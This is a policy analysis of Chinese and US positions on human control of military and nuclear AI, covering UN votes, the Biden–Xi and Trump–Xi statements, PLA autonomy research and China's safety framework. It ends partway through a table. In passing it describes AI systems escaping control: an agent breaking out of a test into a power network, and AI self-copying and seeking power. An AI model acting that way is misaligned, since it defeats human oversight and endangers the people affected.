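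Switzerland and Egypt voted yes but had reservations. Switzerland thought the text failed to address what is distinctive about ensuring human control in the nuclear field, and could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in an effort to win over nuclear states that "still elected to turn their back".

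The votes are a poor guide to what each state thinks of human control. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although their 2022 pledge already covered both the information behind a nuclear decision and its execution. China, which had accepted much less, abstained. All nine countries with nuclear weapons abstained or voted no, which suggests that they mostly wanted to avoid outside rules. China's abstention is therefore weak evidence that it plans to automate its warning systems.

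On the same day, the UN General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI and decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. According to the United Nations, five states voted against the resolution and five abstained, but China neither voted against it nor abstained. This shows that China's reservations are specific to nuclear weapons.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The request to publish a national policy was probably the easiest part for China to meet. China could have repeated Xi's words in a formal document and said that they applied to its own forces.

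### A cheap promise or a first concession

There is a strong case that the 2024 sentence required little of China. Under China's existing doctrine, Xi would make the decision anyway, and Sullivan did not think anyone was about to let a machine make it. The sentence leaves out the uses of AI that a modernizing nuclear force would want, no outsider can check compliance, and Biden was about to leave office. These points are consistent with MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the diplomats were negotiating only over when and where to announce what both sides already believed.

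China's long delay in accepting the sentence is odd if accepting it required no concession. Dean had publicly asked for it in May, China had refused the Seoul text in September, and GZERO Media describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. A government that only wanted to look responsible would have agreed at once to get the credit.

China's resistance is easier to understand as part of its general approach to nuclear diplomacy. Beijing argues that the United States and Russia, with far larger arsenals, should cut them first. In July 2024 it also proposed that the five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first, which Washington has never been willing to do. China probably saw an American request for a statement on AI as an attempt to draw it into nuclear talks on American terms while its own proposal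 went unanswered. By agreeing in Lima, Xi slightly weakened China's bargaining position, but the PLA gave up nothing.

The statement gives advocates of cooperation some support. China made a nuclear commitment to the United States while arms control talks were suspended, and got no visible concession on Taiwan or chips in return. This is evidence that Beijing will sometimes separate AI risk from its other disputes with Washington when the request is modest and comes from the president.

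Hawks can point out that the commitment was too narrow to constrain anyone, and that China did not support the broader language Mexico proposed a year later. Their argument is weaker when they treat this as peculiar to China, since the United States voted against the same text.

### Fear of AI and fear of accidental war

Sullivan called the sentence a step on both AI safety and nuclear risk reduction. A leader who feared accidental war and one who feared losing control of AI would both want a person to give the launch order, but they would disagree about using AI for early warning. A leader worried about accidents might welcome it if tests showed that it made fewer mistakes than people. A leader worried about losing control of advanced AI would be reluctant to put it anywhere near nuclear weapons. He would care as much about the warning data and communication links as about the launch order,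 because a system that controlled what he saw could steer his decisions.

In Lima, China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both leaders would want. It said nothing there about the points on which they would differ, and it abstained on those at the UN in New York. The published Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention AI systems pursuing their own goals or resisting their operators. The closest phrase, about the need to "deal with risks of AI systems", appears only in the spokesperson's text and could refer to almost any risk.

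Xi also had a political reason to agree. The Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and the decision to use nuclear weapons is the most important one its chairman could make. He would not want to lose that decision to a general or a machine, so he could have accepted the statement's wording even if he had no concern about AI accidents or loss of control.

Many motives could have led Xi to agree to the statement, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose, as a guess, that a leadership afraid of losing control of AI had a 90 percent chance of agreeing by the end of Biden's term, and one without that fear had a 70 percent chance. The ratio of about 1.3 would raise a 50 percent estimate that China's leaders have this fear to 56 percent. The months of delay lower that estimate, since leaders with this fear should have needed less persuasion. The statement is probably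 somewhat stronger evidence that they fear accidental nuclear war, but China's long-standing nuclear doctrine gave it reason to say the same thing before anyone worried about AI.

A Chinese policy limiting AI in early warning would be much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk than the Biden–Xi statement. If Beijing said which early-warning tasks it would not give to AI, or promised that people would independently check any warning before it reached Xi, it would be restricting a system that the PLA is now expanding. A government worried only about who gives the order to use nuclear weapons would have little reason to accept those limits.

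## The 2026 Trump–Xi exchanges on human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and AI came up each time. The two governments gave matching accounts of a new AI dialogue and of a channel for reporting AI incidents. Only the American side claimed, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, that the presidents had also agreed on military AI.

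### Beijing, May 13–15

After Trump's visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China. The ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent said it would cover keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable. On July 24, ten weeks after the summit, the ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, said only that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, as Wen and Ma (2026) reported in *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, so the talks had probably not started on Bessent's schedule.

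Chinese scholars writing around the time of the visit were more specific about military AI than either government. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the 2024 consensus on nuclear use to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing risk. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed red lines in nuclear command as a suitable subject, but warned that China would not accept rules the United States had written alone. These scholars do not speak for the government, but their work shows that officials in Beijing had proposals on military AI available if they had wanted them.

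Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, helped push the two governments toward talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, she writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that US companies would keep such systems to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. In her view, this gave China a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. The worry she describes is about misuse rather than AI escaping human control.

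### Washington, September 23–25

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit. On September 24, Xi told Trump at the White House that people must keep control of AI and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. He also said they should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a complaint about chip controls. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Xinhua's account of the talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), quotes neither president on weapons.

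The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue's next meeting is due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Safety researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people, so the dialogue's name isn't evidence that the governments intend to discuss such systems.

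Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the channel but called the technology "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House had said the two leaders agreed on the new term. When a reporter asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected its wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). This was a polite way of not objecting, but it fell short of the agreement that the White House had announced.

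The incident channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious AI incident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had given one reason for it in May, warning that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent broke out of a test and into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion, which might prevent retaliation. But the governments have not said which incidents would justify a warning. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

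China's foreign ministry separately announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident involving a PLA drone would more naturally be handled through that arrangement than through the AI channel, whose stated purpose does not mention weapons.

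### Shenzhen, November 19: two accounts

On November 16, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The meeting went ahead on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), contains the same sentence and adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Both versions report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but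 neither mentions an agreement on military AI.

Bessent, who had traveled with Trump, told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of the interview, does not mention a written text. Trump said the same day that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but the remark it quoted was not about the military.

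News coverage in the following days reported no Chinese confirmation or denial of Bessent's statement, and no joint text. Beijing probably did not respond publicly, but a Chinese defense ministry briefing could have addressed the statement without attracting foreign attention. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

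Trump's promise of joint rules seems at odds with his remarks in Shenzhen, where he warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September, he had also been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The simplest explanation is that Trump opposes worldwide rules but will accept a few understandings with China alone. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the result in such terms, but the site mostly repackages other outlets' news.

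Xi's call for coordination is weak evidence of concern, for the same reason that China's openness to a treaty in Geneva is. He could expect Trump to refuse anything ambitious, so he risked little by sounding more willing to cooperate. Still, he kept AI on the agenda three days after the new chip restrictions, whereas in July 2024 China had suspended nuclear arms control talks over arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing evidently valued the AI dialogue, or a calmer relationship with Washington, enough not to retaliate in the same way.

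### Whether the new dialogue met

The White House and Xinhua both called the November meeting the "next" one, so they probably counted the September discussions as the first round. If so, the dialogue began among the officials negotiating over trade. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel during those talks.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase could cover weapons, but he did not apply it to them. A week later, EconoTimes still described the November talks as due. Public reports do not establish whether a separate round took place that month, who attended or whether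 military AI was on its agenda.

The Chinese officials Xinhua named at the Shenzhen meeting were Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Politburo member Huang Kunming. None is a military officer. Xi could make a military promise without one in the room, but the PLA would have to carry it out.

### How far Bessent's version goes beyond the 2024 statement

| Wording | Who published it | What it covers | The human's role |
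|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control |
| Xi in Shenzhen | China | All AI | Control |
| Bessent: "any military decisions that SI makes" | A US official | Every military decision made by AI | Involvement |
| Bessent: "no major military operation" | A US official | The launch of major operations | Involvement |

Taken literally, the promise about "any military decisions" would require a person to take part whenever a drone selects a truck and attacks it, since that is a military decision. This would rule out most of the weapons that states have been arguing about at the UN. Bessent probably didn't mean this. On the day he spoke, American diplomats were in Geneva resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

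The version about major operations is more plausible and much less demanding. If Xi ordered a blockade of Taiwan and the PLA sent out hundreds of drones that choose their own targets, the promise would be kept, because a human launched the operation. This version covers conventional war, which the 2024 statement did not, but it does not restrict autonomous weapons. It also replaces "control" with the weaker word "involved".

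The threshold is also a problem because a war may begin with a small incident. The accidents that Stokes and Remler fear, such as a collision between autonomous ships, are not clearly major operations. An agreement meant to prevent accidental escalation would need to cover minor encounters, where commanders are most tempted to let machines act alone.

Bessent's version also adds nothing on early warning or the rest of nuclear command, where Sun and Cai had proposed red lines. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). It is unclear whether the agreements covered AI.

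### What one side's report can show about the other

In Shenzhen, Xi may have explicitly accepted a rule on military operations, which his officials then chose not to publish. Trump may instead have raised the subject and taken Xi's general statement about human control as assent, or Xi may simply not have objected.

The omission from China's official account does not prove that Bessent was wrong. After the 2024 meeting in Lima, the main Chinese readout left out the presidents' line on developing military AI prudently, but the foreign ministry published it a few hours later. No similar follow-up is known after Shenzhen. The September dispute over "super intelligence" is a closer parallel. The White House reported an agreement, but China, when asked, expressed only respect for the American wording. Bessent may have described a similar courtesy as an agreement.

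The lack of a Chinese denial slightly supports Trump's account, because China does sometimes contradict American claims. In April 2025, it publicly denied his claim that the two governments were negotiating over tariffs. But a denial this time would have put China in the awkward position of saying it had not agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. It would also have embarrassed Trump shortly before the two presidents' fourth meeting of the year, due in Miami in mid-December.

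Given that China has not confirmed Bessent's account, it seems about as likely as not that Xi knowingly accepted the military rule. This estimate rests on guessed probabilities. Someone who had heard only Bessent's interview might put the chance that Xi explicitly accepted the rule at 70 percent. If he did accept it, there might be a 50 percent chance that China would publish nothing about it. If he did not, China would almost certainly publish nothing. The likelihood ratio for the silence is then about 0.5, which lowers the estimate from 70 to about 54 percent.

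An unpublished promise is also weaker than a published one. In 2024, Chinese officials and officers could read in Xinhua that Xi wanted people to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and foreign governments could quote the sentence back to him. Neither is possible with Bessent's version. If the PLA ever lets software start an operation, Beijing can say it never made the promise. Bessent's statement puts more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, because Washington announced the rule and would look foolish breaking it.

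Even if Xi did accept the rule, that would be weak evidence that he fears losing control of AI, because the Party's insistence on commanding its army would be reason enough to accept it. His own sentence in Shenzhen is somewhat stronger evidence. In September he had paired human control with preventing misuse, and in November he paired it with AI's safety risks and said that control must "always" be kept. This is slightly closer to a worry about machines escaping their operators. But Chinese officials had used the phrase for years, and Xi attached no restriction on China's own systems to it.

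## What the Chinese military builds and writes about AI

Chinese diplomats have avoided promises that would require the PLA to give up a weapon. The PLA could still show restraint by keeping people in decisions that a machine would make faster. Its doctrine, its requests to suppliers and its officers' published articles give some idea of whether it does.

### Intelligentized warfare

In 2020, Xi summed up the PLA's modernization in three steps: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization means modern weapons in large numbers, and informatization means collecting their data over networks. Intelligentization means using AI to manage that data, speed up decisions and automate weapons, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026). For that paper, researchers at RAND, an American research organization,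 reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in the military press and in 16 journals where PLA researchers publish.

Fu Wanjuan of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described the goal as opening a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. That is hard to reconcile with China's request that major countries refrain from seeking absolute military advantage.

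Most of the articles concern the *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote in 2024 that intelligent systems could shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and make "instant kills" possible. Two writers from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a scheme in which commanders would not choose the weapon in advance. A list of targets would go out in real time, and software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain "autonomously". The passage Wang and colleagues quote does not mention a person approving the list, though one might still do so.

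A doctrine based on speed gives an army a reason to remove people from decisions. If software prepares a strike in two seconds and an officer takes thirty to approve it, the officer accounts for nearly all the delay. PLA theorists usually expect a compromise. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that they expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers complementing each other. A Chinese military text posted in English by Andrew Erickson (2024), an American scholar of the PLA, goes further and predicts that future weapons will completely change "the human-centered control and decision-making model".

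### Decision aids

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the largest study of what the PLA wants to buy. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset to find those on command, intelligence and targeting.

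PLA units asked for software that would predict political tensions from news and social media, combine satellite and radar data to track ships, and pick out submarines by sound. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, identifying and tracking targets. A person could still decide whether to fire, though the requests don't establish that one would.

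Many of the requests had small budgets, and the deadlines were often only three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was mostly experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons and could not tell whether any of the products worked or entered service. They also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, so their findings cover systems that advise commanders much more than weapons that attack by themselves.

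A contract is firmer evidence than a request because the buyer has chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyzes 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. State-owned companies won the most work, but smaller and newer firms also had a substantial role. The PLA is paying for some of this technology, though an award doesn't show that soldiers use it.

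### Drone swarms

Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have tested swarm software on real aircraft. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 state television report that one operator could control more than 200 drones as they flew in formation and divided up tasks such as reconnaissance. If such a swarm were sent to attack, and each drone found a target within the same ten minutes, the operator would have about three seconds to consider each one. That is too little time to meaningfully approve each strike, though the operator could still launch or recall the swarm.

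State television showed a swarm system called Atlas in March 2026, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. That September, the state-owned electronics company CETC said China was moving from small swarm demonstrations to "systematic deployment" (Liang 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). CETC has an interest in saying so, but it also warned readers in its article not to mistake hundreds of drones flying together for combat effectiveness.

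Wang and colleagues were more cautious, finding only conceptual discussion of faster kill chains and cooperation among many machines in PLA publications, and no evidence of applications in service. The research nevertheless points toward less human supervision. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked work on lethal swarms that would fight in cities, possibly in Taiwan, with minimal human oversight. China's proposed ban would not stop this work, because it covers only weapons that meet all five of its criteria, and a swarm that can tell its targets apart does not.

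### Robots and uncrewed aircraft

At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade shows that equipment exists and that the government wants people to see it. Even footage of a flight may reveal little. The PLA has shown its GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter, but FlightGlobal notes that little is known about the drone.

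Chinese state media also frequently feature four-legged robots, which Chinese reports often call robotic wolves. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, insists that they "are not propaganda props" and considers Taiwan the most likely place for their use. It describes both semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. The difference matters a great deal here, but nobody can tell from a photograph which kind a robot is.

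The drones that the PLA is known to use show the least autonomy. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (August 2026) showed army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat, and gave no indication that software chose the target. The same week, the Japanese edition of People's Daily reported that the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, was using drones to gather information on targets.

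### Language models

Reuters found that a dozen PLA tenders published in 2025 mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story. Neither DeepSeek nor the defense ministry answered Reuters' questions. Twelve tenders are a small sample, but Probasco and colleagues also found requests to deploy DeepSeek models.

A language model that summarizes intelligence leaves a human in command but can shape what he believes. The PLA has gone further in simulation: in 2024, the South China Morning Post described an AI "virtual commander" that held supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. Its developers confined it to a laboratory. An institution worried about control would impose that limit, but so would almost any army with an untested commander.

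| System | Strongest public evidence | Human role the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Software to control 80 or more aircraft | Tender | Not specified |
| Swarm of more than 200 drones | Test on real aircraft | One operator for the whole swarm |
| Atlas swarm | Televised demonstration | A command vehicle, with its part in attacks unclear |
| Autonomous combat aircraft | Parade, some film of flights | Unknown |
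| Army scouting and strike drones | Film of use | No sign of autonomy |
| DeepSeek models | Tenders | Not specified |
| Virtual commander | Laboratory war games | None inside the game |

The Pentagon's assessment fits the table. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* describes China as "still developing the concepts and capabilities" for intelligentized warfare. None of the evidence shows the PLA either fielding or giving up weapons that pick and attack targets without a person.

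### What PLA writers worry about

PLA writers discuss unreliable AI often and in detail. Wang and colleagues found complaints that the military lacks realistic data for training models, especially for underwater and air combat. Some writers feared that an enemy would plant backdoors or deceive the software with fake signals, maps and videos. Others worried that language models would hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact, and that AI would make mistakes so unlike human ones that an officer would not think to look for them.

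In June 2026, a writer in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to command decisions, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An officer who already favors an attack might receive an assessment that supports it and never see the alternatives. AI safety researchers study sycophancy too, but the PLA writer was worried about losing battles and causing collateral damage.

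Wang and colleagues found little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency", meaning systems that act outside human direction, or to escalation and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Some texts do discuss escalation. Shi Haiming and two colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make military intervention easier, though their example was "an individual hegemonic country", a common Chinese term for the United States. According to the text on Erickson's site, AI will also lower the threshold for war.

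As in nuclear early warning, the difference matters because an army that worries only about errors will hand over more decisions as its software improves. Most of the PLA writing is about errors, so the caution in it could fade as AI gets better.

The scarcity of PLA writing on loss of control is weak evidence that China's leaders are not concerned about it. Suppose that sustained PLA writing on the subject would be 40 percent likely if they feared loss of control and 15 percent likely if they did not. These probabilities are guesses. Finding little such writing then has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 85, or about 0.7, which lowers a 50 percent estimate that they fear it to 41 percent. Wang and colleagues offer several other explanations for the scarcity, including that the PLA keeps sensitive subjects to classified journals or leaves them to civilian experts.

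In March 2026, Jiang Bin of the defense ministry warned of "technological runaway" and said that military AI without limits could bring about the disaster in the film *The Terminator*. The ministry's English transcript, meant for foreigners, says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, but the Chinese version says only that people should take the lead in military uses of AI.

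### Keeping the commander in charge

Writers in PLA Daily consistently hold that human commanders should have the final say over AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly took this position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from wider coverage of the subject, as articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The message persisted despite the PLA's enthusiasm for AI, but it did not become much more common as a share of those articles.

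The usual reason, partly practical and partly ethical, is that a machine cannot answer for its decisions. An article published on New Year's Eve 2024 said that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The article also said that AI lacked self-awareness. According to DT Next, it favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes".

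That model requires less human control than it seems to. Under it, a commander who approves a plan and releases a swarm has done the planning, and drones that choose their own targets are executing the plan. The commander could follow the PLA Daily article and still use a weapon that most governments at the UN would regard as autonomous.

In Lim's sample, articles that defended human command on operational grounds outnumbered those that invoked Party control by more than 20 to one. Lim cautions that operational and political reasons are not separate in the PLA, and that officers who call commanders irreplaceable are also defending their own profession.

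*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) traces Chinese confidence in the human role in warfare to Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars, though a minority of Chinese writers expected the speed of combat to push humans out. Officers can repeat this teaching without having a view on whether AI could become dangerous.

### The Party's command of the gun

The Party's interest in human control shows more clearly in its personnel decisions than in its newspapers. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Official explanations accused them of corruption and of endangering the Party's absolute control over the PLA, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026). By Lim's count, one of the six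 men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remains.

A leader who removes his most experienced generals to protect his authority has a strong reason not to hand that authority to software, whether or not he worries about AI catastrophe.

Distrust of officers can also be a reason to rely on machines. The PLA has long complained that many of its officers cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises on their own, and Probasco and colleagues think it wants decision aids partly to compensate. Lim suggests that Xi may be counting on AI to replace the competence lost in his purges. PLA Daily's writers reject using AI as a substitute for competent officers, but they do not make the decision.

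The problem is worst with drones. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command. They pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, but American analysts doubted that the Party would let frontline officers make decisions. If the Party will not trust a lieutenant to order a strike and cannot wait for a general to approve one, software that follows rules set in Beijing becomes attractive. Such software would tighten the Party's control while removing the person closest to the attack from the decision.

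The Party's insistence on command therefore explains human control over the decision to start a war much better than it explains human control over each weapon. It also makes the PLA's statements weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk, because a leadership without that concern would still want them published.

### What the public record leaves out

The most important fact about an armed drone is whether it waits for a person's approval before attacking, and that usually depends on its software and its operators' orders, which can't be seen at a parade. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are all unclassified, and the originals are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. Wang and colleagues could sometimes read only an article's abstract, and they had no reliable way to tell an influential article from an ignored one.

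PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its articles show what the institution permits its writers to say. Hundreds of articles discuss the quality of data for AI, and a growing number discuss faked reports, but Lim found none suggesting that frightened officers might feed false reports into military AI. The leadership knows that officers falsify results, because regulations issued in late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Silence in the newspaper is therefore a poor guide to what its readers or owners believe, including about losing control of AI.

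None of these studies found a PLA rule specifying which attacks need a person's approval and the minimum time that person must have to decide, though one may exist. Such a rule would be more informative than another several thousand tenders.

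## Civilian safety statements compared with military positions

PLA writers pay little attention to AI that escapes human control. China's civilian officials have described that danger several times since 2023, sometimes in detail. If their warnings express what China's top leaders believe, the rules China proposes for weapons should partly reflect that belief.

### Loss of control in the civilian texts

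Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), calls on "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that develop AI, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A separate paragraph covers military AI in weaker terms. It calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using military AI, and does not mention human control.

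The Global AI Governance Initiative is not binding. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, sent it to the General Assembly "for your reference", as an annex to a letter (United Nations, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration at a British-hosted summit on AI safety. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named as one source "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people want. The declaration neither covers nor excludes military use. Britain led the drafting, so the text is better evidence of what China would accept than of what it would have written itself.

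The most explicit warning comes from China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in September 2024 and updated a year later. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters overview in The Straits Times, the first version stated that it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. Version 2.0 added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. The scenario ends with AI "vying with humanity for control", in the translation quoted in Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). Apart from self-awareness, which many AI safety researchers consider irrelevant, this is the loss-of-control scenario they worry about.

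Version 2.0 of the Framework also contains countermeasures, including "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and a principle that people should keep the final say at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Sheehan and Singer describe the Framework as non-binding but likely to shape technical standards, as the first version did within months. They think its main audience is domestic, partly because the regulator released it during a national cybersecurity week and not at the UN meetings a week later. A domestic audience makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners, since Chinese companies and ministries have to act on it.

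Sheehan and Singer report neither a rule for the armed forces in the Framework nor an exemption for them. The guidance is for AI developers, providers and users, and *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, classes the first version as applying mainly to the private sector. The drafters' concern about weapons is that extremists could learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical ones.

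At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi himself called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He also asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not mention weapons or armed forces. The closest he came was to criticize countries that overstretch national security and put their own security above that of others.

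### The Defense Ministry's warning in March 2026

In early 2026, days before the United States struck Iran, the Pentagon and Anthropic began a dispute over how the American military could use Claude, the company's AI model. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reports that Anthropic infuriated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth by insisting that nobody should use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude was then the only leading model running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

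On March 11, Jiang Bin of China's defense ministry responded to the Pentagon's demands by warning of "technological runaway". He also condemned letting AI affect war decisions too much and giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death".

In the defense ministry's bilingual transcript, the Chinese for "runaway" is 失控, the ordinary word for loss of control. The internet regulator uses the same word in its Framework, and Xi used it in Shanghai. A Chinese reader would have seen a defense spokesperson and the regulator warning of the same thing, a connection that is lost in the English.

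The connection is looser than the shared word suggests, because Jiang attributed the danger to American conduct. China's own principle is in a separate sentence. The Chinese version of that sentence has only the phrase about people leading (由人主导), while the English adds a clause on weapons. A Xinhua report carried by China Daily merged the two English sentences, presenting human control of weapons as the way to avoid runaway. Foreign readers therefore saw a firmer and more general commitment than Chinese officers did.

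Jiang's position on autonomous weapons was close to Anthropic's, but official Chinese sympathy for the company did not last. By September the Party newspaper Global Times was attacking Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Chinese officials and state media seem to welcome American safety arguments that embarrass the Pentagon but distrust those that might slow China's AI development.

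### The wording side by side

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, made a clearer statement than Jiang's on June 15, 2026, when he told a UN meeting on military AI that all relevant weapon systems "should remain under human control at all times". Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that he also called the military use of AI an irreversible trend.

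| Text | Wording | Issuing body | Binding force | What it would forbid |
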